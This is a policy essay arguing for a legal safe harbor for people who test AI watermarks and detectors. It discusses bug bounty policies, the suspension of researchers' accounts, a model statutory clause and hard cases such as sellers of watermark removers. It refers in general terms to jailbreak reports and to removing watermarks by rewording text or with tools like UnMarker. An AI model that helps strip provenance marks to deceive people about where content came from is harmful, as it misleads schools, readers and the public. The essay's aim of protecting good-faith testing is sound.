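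GitHub offers a similarly limited promise. It treats research that follows its bug bounty rules as authorised under the CFAA and the DMCA. This protects people who look for flaws in GitHub itself, but not people who use the site to publish an attack on someone else's watermark.

Many companies have promised nothing. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 (36 per cent) had no established way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among the flaws that the policies discussed, companies usually accepted reports about model extraction (copying a model by querying it) but accepted reports about jailbreaking only 27 per cent of the time.

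HackerOne's new safe harbor for AI research is also optional. New programs on its platform automatically get the older safe harbor for ordinary security research, but companies have to opt in to the AI one. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them. They wanted Congress to put a safe harbor for AI research into law.

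A safe harbor in a watermark law would have to block private suits as well as prosecutions, and override contract terms that forbid good-faith tests. Without that override, a researcher could comply with the law and still owe a company damages for breaking its terms.

### Accounts and detectors

A company that cannot sue a researcher can still close the researcher's account. By early 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own account and take responsibility for misuse. Alternatively, companies could keep control of access but offer a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers.

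Advance approval by an institution would work well for large experiments, because the company would know that 50,000 strange requests came from a university laboratory. But people like Horshack may have no institution to approve them. A law should therefore guarantee everyone an appeal and let institutions also offer advance approval.

Watermark detectors are harder to open to researchers than ordinary accounts, because a robustness test can look just like an attack. The EU code does not resolve this conflict.

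One solution would be for a company to give researchers a test version of its watermark, with the same method and settings but a different secret key. Researchers could attack it as often as they liked, and anyone who worked out the test key could not use it to forge the company's real watermark. The company would have to show that the two versions were otherwise the same, or researchers would learn little about the watermark that the public relies on.

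### A research exception or a narrower ban

Legislators can protect researchers by exempting research from a general ban on watermark removal, or by banning removal only when its purpose is to deceive. The COPIED Act mostly takes the second approach, and so does China's ban on "malicious" removal.

The choice affects who has the burden of proof. In American civil cases, a defendant who relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies. Some supporters of safe harbors want this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for independent checks on AI companies, recommends that people who seek protection should have to show that they met its conditions. Longpre and colleagues likewise expect researchers to justify their actions in court if necessary.

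If deception is part of the offence, the plaintiff has to prove it. Suppose a hobbyist uses a program to strip the watermark from 1,000 pictures and posts the program online, and the evidence about the hobbyist's motive is evenly balanced. The hobbyist would win under a ban on deceptive removal but lose under a general ban with a research exception, because the hobbyist would have to prove that the exception applies. In a criminal case, the prosecution would have to prove the deceptive purpose beyond reasonable doubt.

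The choice between an exception and a purpose requirement also affects what researchers must do before anyone sues them. To rely on an exception, they would be wise to keep a written plan, records of every test and copies of their correspondence with the company. A university laboratory may do this anyway, but an amateur probably won't. A purpose requirement also lets a judge dismiss a weak case early if the plaintiff can't point to facts that suggest deception. A judge can rarely do that when the case depends on whether the defendant qualifies for an exception.

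The one real advantage of a general ban is that it is easier to enforce against people who remove marks for bad reasons and say nothing about it. A regulator would only have to show that someone removed the mark. A ban on deceptive removal would also require evidence of purpose, and a careful seller of removal software may leave little evidence.

A purpose requirement does not protect every researcher, because some tests involve real deception, such as the Chinese newspaper's experiment with invented jewellery. It also does not address terms of use, accounts or detectors. University lawyers may find it hard to advise on a law that depends on motive and never mentions research.

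A narrow ban and an explicit safe harbor work best together. The ban would not apply to most researchers, and the safe harbor would cover the remaining cases and override contracts that prohibit the research. The two sides could share the burden of proof. Researchers would have to produce some evidence of good faith, such as a test plan or results, and the other side would then have to disprove good faith.

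### A model clause

In plain words, such a law could read as follows:

1. Nobody may remove, alter or forge a provenance mark in order to deceive someone about where content came from. Nobody may supply or promote a tool or service with the intention that others will use it for such deception.
2. Anyone may test provenance marks and detectors in good faith. Testers may remove, alter and forge marks, write programs that do so, and publish their methods, programs and results.
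3. A test is in good faith if its main purpose is to measure, explain or improve how well marks or detectors work, and the tester takes reasonable care not to harm others. Accurate criticism is not harm. Testers do not need qualifications, an employer or permission.
4. A tester who finds a way to forge a company's marks must tell the company. The tester must then wait 90 days, or until the company fixes the flaw if that is sooner, before publishing details that would let others forge them.
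5. Nobody may prosecute or sue a tester for a good-faith test under this law, the DMCA or computer crime law, or enforce a contract against the test. This does not excuse breaking into another person's computer or account.
6. Once a tester produces some evidence of good faith, whoever brings the case must disprove it. A court decides.
7. A company may not close an account because of a good-faith test. It must give testers enough access to its detector to obtain reliable results, and must give written reasons for any refusal. Testers may appeal to an independent body.

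The waiting period applies only to forgery because a company can often act against it, for example by revoking a certificate. Someone who ignores paragraph 4 loses the safe harbor for the publication but does not automatically break the law, since a plaintiff would still have to prove an intention covered by paragraph 1 or a breach of some other law.

The clause would not protect a testing firm that carelessly certified a weak watermark as strong. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against safe harbors that leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable when something goes wrong. Paragraph 5 avoids this because it covers lawsuits over the test itself, not lawsuits over false assurances to people who relied on the result.

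### Four hard cases

The first is a website that sells a watermark remover for $15 a month and calls it a "research tool". The label alone should not count as evidence of good faith, because any seller can add one. A regulator could look at the advertising, the messages to customers and how people use the service. If thousands of subscribers each upload one essay shortly before a deadline, and the seller's support staff help them avoid detection, the intention in paragraph 1 is fairly easy to prove.

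A more careful seller would be harder to stop. It could publish genuine success rates, promise nothing about essays and keep no record of what customers upload. Charging money would not distinguish it from honest testing firms, which also charge. The clause would probably let some of these sellers escape liability, although their customers would still be liable for any deception of their own.

A safe harbor should also protect tests paid for by competitors, such as when an AI company hires a laboratory to attack a rival's watermark. Competitors have money, expertise and a strong reason to find flaws that the watermark's owner would prefer to ignore. HackerOne's statement lists copying an AI system to build a competing product as conduct that may fall outside good faith. That limit is sensible, but it need not prevent competitors from paying for tests.

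Under the model clause, a laboratory hired to test a rival's watermark qualifies if its main purpose is to measure the watermark, even if its client hopes for an embarrassing result. The laboratory could still mislead people by testing the rival's watermark on 50-word passages and the client's on 500-word passages, since watermarks are harder to detect in short text. False advertising law can deal with that. Legislators could also require testers to name whoever paid for the work, which would help readers judge the result without preventing the test.

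A student who publishes working code on the day of discovery would break the disclosure rules that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Under the model clause, the student can publish at once if the code rewords text until the watermark disappears, but has to tell the manufacturer and wait if the code makes a camera sign fake pictures.

A student who published too early because they didn't know about the waiting period would lose the safe harbor for that publication, but a plaintiff suing under the removal ban would still have to show that the student intended others to use the code for deception. The student would be much worse off under a general tool ban, where a single mistake about the exception could decide the case. Even with the intent requirement, the manufacturer could sue under its contract or the DMCA.

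The last case is a journalist who wants to know whether a detector wrongly labels human writing as AI-generated. The journalist submits 500 old newspaper articles, 500 passages from Claude and 500 that Claude wrote and a person edited. The test removes few marks or none, so the main problem is access. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the media the same free access to detectors as independent researchers, and Anthropic lists media organisations as eligible for its text detector. A freelance journalist might find it harder to show eligibility than a newspaper would, but paragraph 7 would cover both.

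Journalists also need protection from accusations of hacking. Longpre and colleagues note that after The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's tests of its AI model had amounted to hacking. The Justice Department's definition might not help a reporter whose main aim is to inform readers rather than make a product safer. The model clause protects such a reporter because it covers tests that "explain" how well a detector works.

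A journalist who repeated the Chinese newspaper's experiment would need the safe harbor and would have to show reasonable care. Refusing orders for products that don't exist and correcting the false posts afterwards would help show it.

### Would it protect the wrong people?

Critics could object that a safe harbor this broad would mostly help sellers of removal software. A seller would need little more than a table of success rates as evidence of research, and could use the same table in advertising. The regulator would then have to prove the seller's real intent. Critics could add that published attacks would help people who want to deceive others, because a watermark that stops only casual cheats is still useful, and free removal programs would let those cheats remove it.

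The clause would let some sellers escape who would be held liable under a general ban. But a general ban would affect honest people more than its intended targets. A university is easy to identify and its lawyers will tell staff to stop, while an anonymous seller in another country can reopen under a new name. The clause would still let regulators pursue sellers who advertise deception, who are likely to be the easiest to find because they need customers.

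Klyman and colleagues' claim that safety testing brings no additional safety risks is too strong as a general claim. They argue that without testing, foreign adversaries would still find the flaws and the public would not know about them. A hostile government can probably develop its own attack, but a teenager who wants to pass off a fake photograph may not be able to.

Publishing an attack on a text watermark probably does little to help people remove it, because anyone can ask another chatbot for a complete rewrite, which Anthropic concedes removes its watermark. Banning the publication of academic attacks would therefore do little to protect text watermarks, and it would make it harder for schools and newspapers to learn how far they can trust a detector.

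Attacks on image watermarks are a better reason for caution, because programs like UnMarker let less skilled people use experts' work. A legislator worried about this could extend the 90-day wait in paragraph 4 to programs that remove image watermarks, while still letting researchers publish the programs' success rates immediately. The wait would help companies only if they could improve their watermarks within 90 days, and images already in circulation would keep the old ones.
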